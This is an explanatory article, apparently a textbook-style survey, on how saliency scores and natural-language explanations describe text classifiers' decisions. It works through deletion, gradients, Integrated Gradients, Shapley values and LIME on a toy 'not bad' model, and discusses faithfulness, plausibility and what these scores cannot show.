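# Saliency scores and natural-language explanations of text classifiers: what each can tell a reader

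## Text classifiers and the explanations people ask of them

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of categories, or classes. Email services use classifiers to catch spam, and social media platforms use them to find comments that break their rules. Many classifiers are now neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers set by training rather than by hand. These programs output a label without a reason, and people who use the label or are harmed by it often want to know the reason. Researchers in explainability, the study of how to make these systems understandable, have mainly offered two kinds of explanation for text. One is a number for each word, meant to measure how much that word contributed to the label, and the other is an explanation in ordinary sentences.

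### From text to label

A classifier with two classes, positive and negative, can label a one-line film review such as "entirely predictable and lacks energy", an example from the textbook chapter *Masked Language Models*. The classifier's network works on numbers, so a separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the review into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and replaces each token with an integer. In *Behind the pipeline*, Hugging Face's tutorial for a widely used software library, "I hate this so much!" becomes eight integers, one for each of the five words, one for the exclamation mark and one for a marker at either end. In the tutorial's other sentence, the single word "HuggingFace" becomes two tokens. Explanations that score words are actually scoring tokens, so one word can have two scores.

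Inside the network each token becomes a long list of numbers, and layer after layer the network adjusts each list in the light of the other tokens. The last step belongs to a small component, the classifier head. It takes one list that stands for the whole text, multiplies it by a table of learned weights and produces one number for each class. This number is the class score, or logit. It has no fixed range, so a function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

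$$p_c = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

Here $s_c$ is the score of class $c$, and the sum is over all classes. The classifier in the tutorial scores "I hate this so much!" 4.17 for negative and −3.35 for positive, so the probability of negative is 0.9995. Suppose the film review scores 2.1 for negative and −1.3 for positive. Its probability of being negative is then 0.97, so the classifier outputs the label "negative".

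A classifier for toxic comments works the same way. Suppose someone posts "My gay neighbours are idiots about parking", and the classifier gives it a 0.91 probability of being toxic. The platform flags the comment because 0.91 is above its threshold (0.5 in the textbook case, though platforms can choose another value). The 0.91 measures only how strongly the model favours the label. It isn't a reason for the label, since it would be the same number whichever word had produced it.

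Some classifiers' decisions can be explained directly from their calculations. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, classify a film review using logistic regression, which multiplies a handful of counts by learned weights and adds up the products. Three positive words add 7.5 and two negative ones subtract 10. The word "no" subtracts 1.2, three pronouns add 1.5, the length of the review adds 2.9 and a constant adds 0.1. The total is about 0.83, which makes the review positive with a probability of 0.70. The sum explains the result, though the explanation is slightly odd, because without the contribution from its length the same review would be classified as negative. A neural network has no such sum, because its class scores depend on all the tokens at once. A saliency score estimates what one token contributed, and different methods compute that estimate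 in different ways.

### Fine-tuned models and models that read a policy

Developers build classifiers from language models in two ways, and the choice limits the kinds of explanation they can offer later. One way, called fine-tuning, is to take a model that has already learned from a large body of text, add a classifier head, and train it further on examples that people have labelled. The result is usually a small model that does one job. A model trained to detect toxic comments, for example, learns what counts as "toxic" from the labelled comments. The head has one output per class, so a two-class model produces only two numbers and cannot write a sentence about its decision.

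The other way is to give a large language model written instructions, called a prompt. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a prompt that joins an instruction, a policy and the content to judge. The model returns a label, a probability and a chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out before answering. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) uses a prompt that addresses the model as an expert content moderator and asks which labels of a safety policy, such as "intolerance", "rude" and "threat", apply to a post. A platform that changes its rules on insults can then rewrite a paragraph of the policy, whereas with a fine-tuned model it would have to relabel comments and retrain. The model does not have to be very large. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes one with 9 billion parameters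 (the adjustable numbers in a network) that runs on a single consumer graphics card.

A language model outputs text, so the model that labelled the comment can also write a reason for the label. It will nearly always do so when asked, but the reason may have had nothing to do with the label. Jurafsky and Martin caution that a prompted model may be unable to explain its choice of class. Saliency scores are available for both kinds of classifier. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) reports that researchers have recently adapted the scoring methods to models that generate text.

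### Three forms of explanation

Highlighting is the most direct form. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, describe the underlying method as a function that takes a text of *n* tokens and returns *n* numbers. Each number is a saliency score, and the full set is a saliency map, which software usually displays as coloured words. Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues (2022), in *Saliency Map Verbalization*, give the sign a meaning as well: a positive score marks a token that counted towards the label, a negative score one that counted against it. With made-up scores in brackets, the film review might receive these three explanations of the label "negative":

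| Form | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| Saliency map | entirely (0.21) predictable (0.58) and (0.03) lacks (0.64) energy (−0.17) |
| Verbalised saliency | The words "lacks" and "predictable" are most important for this prediction. |
| Self-explanation | The reviewer found the film dull: the plot held no surprises and it never came to life. |

Verbalised saliency translates the saliency map into a sentence. Feldhus and colleagues define the translator as a function of the text and its scores. The classifier is not an input, so the translator cannot correct scores that misrepresent it. The simplest translators fill in a template. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) uses several templates, including one that names the most important tokens, much like the sentence in the table. It also uses a language model to reword the selected evidence more fluently. The sentence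 in the table is easier to take in than the map, but it leaves out three of the five scores.

A self-explanation comes from the same model that made the prediction, so the one in the table must come from a language model prompted to label the review, not a small fine-tuned classifier. Neither "plot" nor "dull" occurs in the review. The model connects the words to the label without referring to any score, while the other two forms leave the reader to work out that connection.

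Hong and Roth distinguish two ways of getting a natural-language explanation from a model. The model can answer first and then justify its answer, or it can write a chain of thought and then answer. A justification written after the answer cannot have influenced it, but a chain of thought could have, because it is part of the input when the model produces the label.

A platform with a fine-tuned classifier might instead have a second model write the reasons for the classifier's decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, discuss a version in which the second model learns from explanations that people wrote. This training teaches the model to sound like those people, but doesn't require it to describe the classifier.

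### Faithfulness, plausibility and simulatability

Jacovi and Goldberg complained that researchers kept confusing two qualities of explanations, faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is how far an explanation reflects what the model used to reach its prediction. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, whether or not it is faithful.

Suppose the explanation for the flagged comment reads: "The comment insults people by calling them idiots." Most readers would accept this, because it is true of the comment and a decent reason to flag it. Somebody then edits the comment and runs the classifier again. It passes "My neighbours are idiots about parking" and flags "My gay neighbours are lovely about parking". Each edited version is a counterfactual, a changed input that shows whether the prediction changes with it. Here the label followed the word "gay" rather than the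 insult. The explanation is therefore plausible but unfaithful. The classifier has learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a good reason for it. Some real toxicity classifiers have had this fault, flagging harmless sentences that mention women, gay people or blind people.

Little seemed wrong before the edits, since the label was defensible and the explanation described the comment accurately. But *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by the researcher Oana-Maria Camburu that distinguishes a faithful explanation, which describes the model's own decision process, from a sound argument for the right answer. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. They worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant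 will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's reasoning.

An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. If a saliency map put all its colour on "gay", many readers would think the highlighting was wrong, when the fault is in the classifier. Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg think a strictly faithful explanation is probably unattainable, because any explanation approximates the model and so loses information. They would rather ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input.

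Simulatability is how well someone given the explanation can predict what the model will output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, distinguish two tests of it. In forward simulation a person predicts the output for an input. In counterfactual simulation the person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, and then predicts the output for an edited version of the input. Hong and Roth turn the second test into a measurement by having a predictor guess twice, first without the explanation and then with it:

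$$\Delta = \text{Score}_{\text{with}} - \text{Score}_{\text{without}}$$

A positive Δ means the explanation helped. Someone who believed the insult explanation would wrongly expect the "lovely" version of the comment to pass.

An explanation can score well on such a test without containing any information about the model. "The review is negative because the reviewer disliked the film," for example, gives away the label. Hase and Bansal guard against this in their forward test by using different texts for the explanations and the predictions. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would do better at their task because the sensible-looking highlights would tend to accompany correct answers, but the highlights would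 have no connection with how the classifier reached its output.

### Who asks, and what they want to know

*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the choice between faithfulness and plausibility depends on what the explanation is for. At least four people might ask for an explanation of how the parking comment was classified, and they would want to know different things.

The developer who maintains the classifier wants to know what the model used here and whether it will cause mistakes elsewhere. For this reader, the insult explanation is harmful because it hides the shortcut the developer is trying to find.

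A moderator who reviews a flagged comment has to decide whether it breaks the rules and the flag should stand. That question is about the comment and the policy, so the moderator could answer it correctly with the help of an explanation that is wrong about the classifier. The risk is that the moderator will also accept a mistaken flag because its explanation sounds just as good. Accepting a model's output when it is wrong is called overreliance.

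An auditor, who checks the system for a regulator or for the company itself, wants to know whether the classifier treats comments that mention gay people differently from otherwise identical comments. A saliency map for a single comment might raise the suspicion that it does, but confirming this requires testing the classifier on many comments, with and without the word "gay".

The person who wrote the comment wants to know why it was flagged and what they can do about it. The answer has to cover which words and which rule were involved, and whether another wording would have passed or there are grounds for an appeal. Because the insult explanation is unfaithful, a writer who followed it would replace "idiots" with something kinder and find the comment flagged again.

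## Computing a saliency score, with a worked example

For a classifier that just adds up its inputs, like the logistic regression in the previous section, every method in this section scores a word as its own term in the sum when the text is compared with an empty one. The methods give different scores when the effect of one word depends on another, as in "not bad".

Suppose a sentiment model scores texts for positive sentiment by the formula

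$$f = -n - 2b + 4nb$$

where $n$ is 1 if "not" is present and 0 if it is absent, and $b$ is 1 or 0 in the same way for "bad". An empty text scores 0, "not" alone scores −1, "bad" alone scores −2, and the full phrase scores −1 − 2 + 4 = 1. Each word counts against a positive label on its own, but the pair counts for it. No real classifier is this small. With only four possible inputs, though, a reader can check every method by hand.

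### Deletion and gradients

The most direct method is deletion, also known as occlusion: remove one word, run the classifier again and see how far the score falls.

$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

Here $x$ is the text, $x_{\setminus i}$ is the text without word $i$, and $\phi_i$ is the saliency score of that word. A text of $d$ words takes $d + 1$ runs of the model. The method requires the model's scores but not access to its internals, and each saliency score is a measured change in the model's output. Removing "not" lowers the model's score for the example from 1 to −2, so "not" has a saliency score of 3. Removing "bad" lowers it from 1 to −1, so "bad" has a saliency score of 2. The two saliency scores add up to 5, although the model's score for the whole phrase is only 1. This is because removing either word removes the bonus of 4 for the pair, so both saliency scores include the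 full bonus.

Deletion is slow on long texts, and gradients are a cheap substitute. The gradient for an input is the rate at which the output changes when that input changes slightly. Software that trains neural networks already computes gradients, by running the network forwards once and then backwards once, but this requires access to the model's weights. Many people multiply the gradient by the input:

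$$\text{gradient}_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \qquad\qquad \text{gradient} \times \text{input}_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

The gradient alone measures sensitivity. Multiplying it by the input estimates how much of the score would disappear if the input shrank to zero and the gradient stayed constant. In the example, the gradient for "not" is −1 + 4b = 3 and the gradient for "bad" is −2 + 4n = 2. Both inputs are 1, so multiplying changes nothing, and the scores are again (3, 2) for ("not", "bad"). They match the deletion scores because the formula is linear in each word when the other is held fixed. A neural network is nonlinear, so the two methods usually give different scores for it.

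*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a simple example in which the function's bend makes the estimate wrong. The function rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the function is flat, so the gradient is 0 and gradient times input is also 0, even though increasing the input from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

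### Integrated Gradients

Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, is to average the gradient over a whole journey instead of taking it at the end. The journey starts from a baseline $x'$, the empty or neutral input with which the method compares the real text, and runs in a straight line to the text:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

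In practice, a program computes the gradient at evenly spaced points on the line, averages the gradients and multiplies the average by the distance travelled. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough, though a translation model took up to 1,000. For their function with the flat top, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average gradient is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, which equals the increase in the function's output.

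The exact scores always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness, so each score is a share of the difference in the model's output between the text and the baseline. If the computed scores don't add up to roughly that difference, the approximation needs more points.

For "not bad" with an empty baseline, both $n$ and $b$ equal $\alpha$ along the line, so the integrals are

$$\text{"not"}: \int_0^1 (-1 + 4\alpha)\, d\alpha = -1 + 2 = 1 \qquad \text{"bad"}: \int_0^1 (-2 + 4\alpha)\, d\alpha = -2 + 2 = 0$$

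The scores are (1, 0). They add up to 1, the difference between the phrase and the empty text.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a team among its players. Here the players are words. Start from an empty text, add the words one at a time in some order, and note how much the score changes as each word arrives. Then average over every possible order:

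| Order of arrival | Change from "not" | Change from "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| "not", then "bad" | −1 − 0 = −1 | 1 − (−1) = 2 |
| "bad", then "not" | 1 − (−2) = 3 | −2 − 0 = −2 |
| Average | 1 | 0 |

The general formula groups the orders by the set $S$ of words that arrived before word $i$:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!} \,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

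$N$ is the set of all $d$ words, and $v(S)$ is the model's score when only the words in $S$ are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in $S$ come before the word being scored. Like deletion, the method needs only the model's scores, but for every subset of the text. A twenty-word text has over a million subsets, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, puts the practical limit for exact calculation at about twenty words. For longer texts, programs sample some of the orders or subsets.

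Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought the idea to a wide audience under the name SHAP. They proved that, among methods that give each feature a number and add the numbers up, only Shapley values have all three of the following properties. The numbers add up to the model's output; a missing feature gets zero; and if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before to every combination of the other features, its number does not fall. The proof takes $v$ as given, so someone still has to decide what the model's score is when words are missing. Sarpong and Commey regard this as often the most consequential choice in the calculation.

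Integrated Gradients and Shapley values agree on "not bad" because the formula only multiplies and adds the two words' values. They can disagree on other functions. Sundararajan and colleagues gave the example of a function that outputs the smaller of its two inputs, with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the input that equals 1, because that input sets the output at every point on the line from the baseline to the inputs. Shapley values give each input half the credit. Although Sundararajan and colleagues were promoting Integrated Gradients, they admitted that preferring either answer was somewhat subjective.

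### LIME

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, replaces the classifier with a simple stand-in that imitates it on texts close to the one in question. The program makes many copies of the text with random words missing, runs the classifier on each, and fits a weighted sum of words to the results:

$$\min_{\beta} \; \sum_{z} \pi(z) \Big( f(z) - \beta_0 - \sum_j \beta_j z_j \Big)^2$$

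Each $z$ is one copy, with $z_j$ equal to 1 if word $j$ was kept and 0 if it was removed. The weight $\pi(z)$ is larger for copies with fewer words removed. The coefficient $\beta_j$ is the saliency score of word $j$ and represents the typical effect of having the word in texts like this one. The method needs only the model's scores, for 5,000 copies by default. Ribeiro and colleagues limited the number of words in the explanation so that people could understand it.

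With equal weights and one copy of each version of "not bad", the coefficient of a word is the average score with it minus the average score without it:

$$\text{"not"}: \frac{1 + (-1)}{2} - \frac{-2 + 0}{2} = 1 \qquad \text{"bad"}: \frac{1 + (-2)}{2} - \frac{-1 + 0}{2} = 0$$

This again gives (1, 0), with a constant $\beta_0$ of −1. The stand-in fits the model poorly, because no weighted sum can reproduce a model in which two negatives make a positive. It gives the full phrase 0 when the model gives it 1, and it is also wrong by exactly 1 on each of the other three versions.

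Equal weights are not what users of the software get. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, worked out the weights in the default version. They depend only on the number $s$ of distinct words missing and on a setting called the bandwidth, $\nu$, which is 0.25 by default:

$$\pi = \exp\left( -\frac{\big(1 - \sqrt{1 - s/d}\,\big)^2}{2\nu^2} \right)$$

For a two-word text, this gives the full phrase a weight of 1, each single word 0.50, and the empty text 0.0003. Fitting the same four versions with these weights gives scores of (3.00, 2.00), the same as deletion. The empty text now has so little weight that the fit passes almost exactly through the other three versions. With a very large bandwidth, the weights become equal and the scores return to (1, 0). Mardaoui and Garreau knew of no principled way to choose the bandwidth. In one of their experiments, the word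 "came" had a negative score at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2.

Lundberg and Lee found the weights that make the same kind of fit produce Shapley values, and called the method Kernel SHAP. It gives infinite weight to the full text and the empty text, so the stand-in must match the classifier exactly on both. For "not bad", the constant must therefore be 0 and the two saliency scores must add up to 1. Of the pairs that add up to 1, (1, 0) is the closest to −1 and −2, the classifier's scores for "not" and "bad" alone.

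### Why "bad" scores zero

| Method | What it needs | Cost for $d$ words | ("not", "bad") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | model's scores | $d + 1$ runs | (3, 2) |
| Gradient × input | gradients | one run forwards, one backwards | (3, 2) |
| Integrated Gradients | gradients, a baseline | usually 20 to 300 gradients | (1, 0) |
| Shapley values | model's scores, a rule for missing words | $2^d$ runs, fewer with sampling | (1, 0) |
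| LIME, equal weights | model's scores, a rule for missing words | 5,000 runs by default | (1, 0) |
| LIME, default weights | the same | the same | (3, 2) |

"Bad" adds 2 to the score when "not" is present and subtracts 2 when "not" is missing, so a method that averages over both situations gives it a score of zero. Deleting "bad" from this sentence still changes the score from 1 to −1 and the label from positive to negative, because "not" is present. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients split the bonus of 4 evenly, so "not" gets −1 + 2 = 1 and "bad" gets −2 + 2 = 0. Deletion gives the whole bonus to each word, so "not" gets −1 + 4 = 3 and "bad" gets −2 + 4 = 2.

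The zero comes from a cancellation, so a reader who took it to mean that "bad" was irrelevant would be wrong. The 2 from deletion is also misleading, because it doesn't show that this model treats "bad" as a negative word everywhere except next to "not". Both results are correct, but deletion compares the phrase with "not" alone, while the averaging methods start from an empty text. If Integrated Gradients also uses "not" alone as the baseline, $n$ stays at 1, the gradient for "bad" is 2 all along the line, and the scores are (0, 2), as with deletion. Sarpong and Commey use a similar example, the product of two inputs, to argue that a saliency score has a meaning only relative to the comparison behind it. Methods also often disagree on real classifiers, where there is no formula to consult.

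### Choices that text forces on the user

In the example, "not" and "bad" were each a single number, and removing a word meant setting its number to zero. A real classifier represents each token as an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and it is less obvious which values would represent a missing token.

The baseline for Integrated Gradients is usually a list of zeros in place of every embedding, which doesn't correspond to any text. Sundararajan and colleagues defended this choice because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so a zero embedding can represent a word with no importance. They also advised checking that the model's score for the baseline is close to zero. If it isn't, the saliency scores add up to the difference between the model's scores for the text and the baseline, and a reader needs the baseline score to interpret them. In their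 translation example, they kept the markers at the start and end of the sentence and zeroed the rest. The points on the line between the zeros and the text don't correspond to real words either. Other researchers have proposed paths that stay closer to real words, and these give different scores.

Deletion, LIME and Shapley values all require a choice of what replaces a removed word. By default, LIME cuts out every occurrence of the word at once, so one score covers every "not" in a review, even if only one of them stood next to "bad". *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) describes a version of LIME that replaces the word with an "unknown word" token. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the value zero for deletion. Cutting a word out can leave a broken sentence such as "The film is not", and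 the score may then reflect the broken grammar as well as the loss of the word. Substituting a word that fits the sentence avoids this but changes the comparison. If "good" replaces "bad", the score measures the effect of "bad" relative to "good" rather than to no word at all.

Gradient methods produce one number for every number in a token's embedding, so the user has to combine them into one score per token. Adding them up preserves completeness and lets a token count against the label. The L2 norm (the length of the list as a vector) is never negative, so it can show how strongly a token counted but not in which direction. Atanasova and colleagues compared this norm with the average, which ranks tokens the same way as the sum. They found that, across three tasks and three types of model, gradient times input did much better with the norm, and with the average it was often among the worst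 methods. They suspected that averaging so many numbers smooths out the differences between tokens. A user who wants signed scores may therefore have to accept a worse ranking.

Readers want scores for words, but a word may consist of several tokens. With Integrated Gradients, the tokens' scores can be added and the total stays correct. With deletion, it is better to remove all of a word's tokens at once. If "not bad" were one word made of two tokens, deleting the whole word would give it a score of 1 − 0 = 1, while adding the scores from separate deletions would give it 5.

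The last choice is which output to explain, since one token can have a different score for each class. In a two-class model, a token that raises both logits equally doesn't affect the decision, but a saliency map for either logit would still highlight it. Explaining the difference between the logits instead avoids this problem.

Explaining the probability also avoids it, but a probability near 0 or 1 changes little for a given change in the logits. The film review in the previous section had logits 3.4 apart and a probability of 0.97. Deleting a word that narrows this gap by 1 lowers the probability only to 0.92. In a review with a gap of 0.5, the same reduction lowers the probability from 0.62 to 0.38 and changes the label. LIME normally approximates the probability. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that logits would suit LIME's weighted sum better because they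 have no upper or lower limit, but that the scores would then describe something further from the decision.

This choice affects the order of the tokens as well as the size of their scores. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, ran Integrated Gradients on the logit, probability and log probability of the same output token. The resulting token orders had rank correlations of 0.47 to 0.62 with one another, where 1 means the same order.

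### Attention weights

Most current text classifiers are transformers, networks that use attention weights, which resemble saliency scores. In a given layer, these weights determine how much information from each of the others goes into each token's representation. They are positive, add up to 1, and require no extra computation. For a while, many researchers displayed them as explanations.

Two papers from 2019 criticised the practice, and *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) summarises both. Jain and Wallace showed that very different attention weights could produce the same prediction. Serrano and Smith found that removing tokens with high attention often changed little, while removing tokens with low attention sometimes changed the result completely. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that Jain and Wallace had set too strict a standard. *Explainable Statute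 Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) summarises their argument as saying that attention can be an explanation without being the only possible one. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed testing attention case by case, for instance by checking whether a model performs worse with uniform attention, or whether retraining it from a different random start produces similar weights.

More recent experiments change the attention weights and watch what the model does. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) pushed small language models to attend more to articles, prepositions and punctuation. Attention to those tokens rose by 16 to 24%. Two of the models behaved no differently, a third showed signs of getting worse, and the effects on a fourth roughly cancelled out. They concluded that these tokens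 matter through the information in the lists of numbers that represent them, not through the attention they receive. But they had checked the rise only for nearby tokens, while the missing effects were at longer distances, and none of the models was a classifier.

The dispute isn't over, but the objections to using raw attention as a saliency score are strong even without these experiments. Attention weights have no sign and aren't specific to any class, and Sundararajan and colleagues had already noted that attention is only one way a token can influence the output. It is safer to use attention as one part of a score. Grad-SAM, described in *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025), multiplies attention weights by their gradients, so that attention counts only where the output depends on it.

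### Generative language models

A language model that reads a policy and writes a label has no classifier head, but it does have a logit for every token it could write next. If it answers "toxic", the logit of "toxic" can play the part of the class score, and all the methods above will run. Subtracting the logit of the alternative answer gives the words that favoured "toxic" over that alternative. For an answer of several tokens, the usual target is the sum of their log-probabilities:

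$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the token written at step $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is everything the model wrote before it. The earlier tokens are both outputs and inputs to the next step, so whoever makes the saliency map has to decide whether they can receive scores. Nguyen argues that a saliency map for a generative model is meaningless until its maker has specified this, as well as which score to explain, which part of the output to explain, what stays fixed and how the model generates text.

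Nguyen tested how much it matters which tokens can receive scores by running Integrated Gradients on a model's answers to 120 factual questions. When every token could receive a score, the model's own earlier words received 29% of the total (ignoring signs), the question 25%, and the general instructions 10%. The other 36% went to formatting tokens that mark the parts of a chat, much of it to the marker at the beginning. When the model's own words stayed fixed and only the prompt could receive scores, nearly half of the top five prompt tokens changed.

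A moderation model that reasons before it answers is especially prone to this problem. Suppose it writes that the parking comment insults the neighbours, and then writes "toxic". A map for "toxic" may put most of its colour on "insults", which appears in the model's reasoning but not in the comment. It would be what Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy to conclude that the comment hardly mattered. If the reasoning and the policy are held fixed, the map covers only the comment, but it leaves out the comment's influence through the reasoning. Walker and Ewetz's CAGE (2025), one of the methods Nguyen reviews, is designed to include that indirect influence by following it from one generated token to the next.

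Other researchers have built methods around the way these models work. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, propose Grad-ELLM, which computes a map for each token the model writes. In a given layer, token $i$ passes on a list of numbers $v_i$, scaled by an attention-like weight $\lambda_i$. Grad-ELLM multiplies what the token passes on by the gradient $w$ of the output token's logit, and adds up the products:

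$$H_i = \max\Big(0, \; \sum_c w_c \, \lambda_i \, v_{ic}\Big)$$

The index $c$ runs over the positions in the list. The method then combines the results from several layers. Unlike deletion, it needs no extra forward runs for each prompt token. However, it replaces negative totals with zero, so it cannot show that a word counted against the label.

Older methods can also fail on newer models. Many large language models are now mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each token through a few of many sub-networks. As Integrated Gradients moves from the baseline to the text, the router keeps changing its selection, which causes jumps in the output that the gradients don't capture. On one such model, Nguyen found that even with 200 points on the line, the sum of the scores was typically off by 47% from the total it should equal. Holding the router's selection constant reduced the error to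 17%. The scores were no longer shares of a known total, but they still had some value, since their rankings beat random ones in most tests.

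## Questions that saliency scores cannot answer

People who want an explanation are usually asking something that saliency scores don't answer, even when the scores are correct. If the baseline is sensible, the scores add up to the right total, and they explain the intended class score, then each one correctly measures how much one token counted, relative to that one baseline text and under one rule for sharing credit among the tokens.

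### What a correct map leaves open

Someone who disagrees with a label often wants to know what would change it. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) gives the example of a glowing film review that ended with "7/10", which the paper's classifier labelled positive. Changing only the rating, to "4/10", made the label negative. A saliency map might well have given "7/10" a high score, but it would not have shown which replacement would reverse the label, or that this one change was enough.

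A saliency map with one score per word cannot show the effect of words acting together. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score single words give positive scores to both "never" and "fails", as if the classifier treated "fails" as praise. But masking "never" turns the prediction negative, so the positive prediction comes from the two words together.

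Saliency scores also can't show how a classifier handled negation. Huang and Chan give the example of a negative film review containing the phrase "very little positive", where highlighting "positive" alone would mislead. Highlighting all three words is better, but it still doesn't show whether "little" reversed the effect of "positive" or counted against the film on its own.

Word order isn't a property of any single token, so it gets no score. "Good, not bad" and "bad, not good" contain the same words, and a map of either phrase doesn't show whether swapping "good" and "bad" would affect the classifier's output. How much word order matters depends on the task. *Out of Order* (2020) compares LIME scores before and after shuffling the words around the scored word. The scores hardly changed on most tasks, but they fell when the task was to judge whether a sentence was grammatical or whether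 one text followed from another. *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?* (2024) reports that scrambling film-review sentences almost never changed the predictions. When the task was to judge whether one text followed from another, agreement with the original predictions could fall almost to chance.

Saliency scores for an input cover only the words in it, so they cannot show whether the classifier relied on a missing word. If a classifier labels "The acting is fine" negative, it may treat "fine" as a negative word, or it may rely on the absence of stronger praise such as "superb". In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) found that image classifiers do use absences. One recognised an Irish setter partly by the lack of another breed's snout. They suggest computing the scores for a class on inputs from other classes, where the missing feature is present and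 can get a negative score. They tested this only on images, but the equivalent for text would be to compute scores for the label "negative" on positive reviews.

Saliency scores also cannot show whether a classifier uses context to determine a word's meaning. In "That gig was sick", a high positive score for "sick" is equally consistent with a classifier that picks up the slang meaning from the context and one that has learned to count "sick" as praise everywhere, including in "The food made me sick".

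Finally, a reader may want to know why the classifier chose this class and not another. Suppose a news classifier labels "Apple sues Samsung over chip patents" as business. The word "sues" might explain why the label isn't technology without explaining why it isn't world news. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) gives a simpler example. "Elmo drank the water because he was thirsty" explains why Elmo drank, but not why he chose water over tea. Saliency scores for the difference between two logits do address one such contrast. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) instead works with the model's internal representation of the text, keeping only the part that separates the two labels. Somebody still has to choose the second label, and a different choice can change how the words rank.

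### The impossibility theorem

A careful reader might hope to work out at least some of these answers from the scores. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that for an important group of methods this hope has no general basis. The group consists of methods that are both complete and linear:

$$\text{complete:} \quad \sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}\,[f(X)]$$

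$$\text{linear:} \quad \text{if } f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j), \text{ then } \phi_j(f) = \phi_j(f_j)$$

Here $\phi_j$ is the score of feature $j$, and $X$ is a baseline input, either fixed or drawn at random from many. Completeness is the same property as in the previous section, except that the baseline's output is an average if there are many baselines. Linearity applies when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature. Each feature must then get the score it would have if its function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

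Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's question as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the model behaves in one way when a feature changes, and the alternative is that it behaves in some other way. They formalise two practical tasks this way. In recourse, the user wants to know whether raising or lowering a feature would raise the output, as a loan applicant might ask about income. In spurious feature detection, the user wants to know whether the output depends on a feature the model should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. The writer of the parking comment has a recourse question, and an auditor worried about the word "gay" has a question about a spurious feature.

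The user looks only at the scores and follows some rule for deciding whether to reject the null hypothesis. The rule's specificity is the probability of keeping the null hypothesis when it is true, and its sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the alternative is true. Both are worst-case figures, taken over all the models that fit the hypothesis in question. The theorem is that for any complete and linear method, and any rule,

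$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A user who ignores the scores and tosses a coin has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.5 each, which reaches this limit. In that sense, SHAP and Integrated Gradients can do no better than guessing.

Two small models show why: the "not bad" model from the previous section, $f = -n - 2b + 4nb$, and $g = n$, which depends only on "not".

| Text | $f$ | $g$ |
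|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 0 |
| not | −1 | 1 |
| bad | −2 | 0 |
| not bad | 1 | 1 |
| Scores for ("not", "bad") | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

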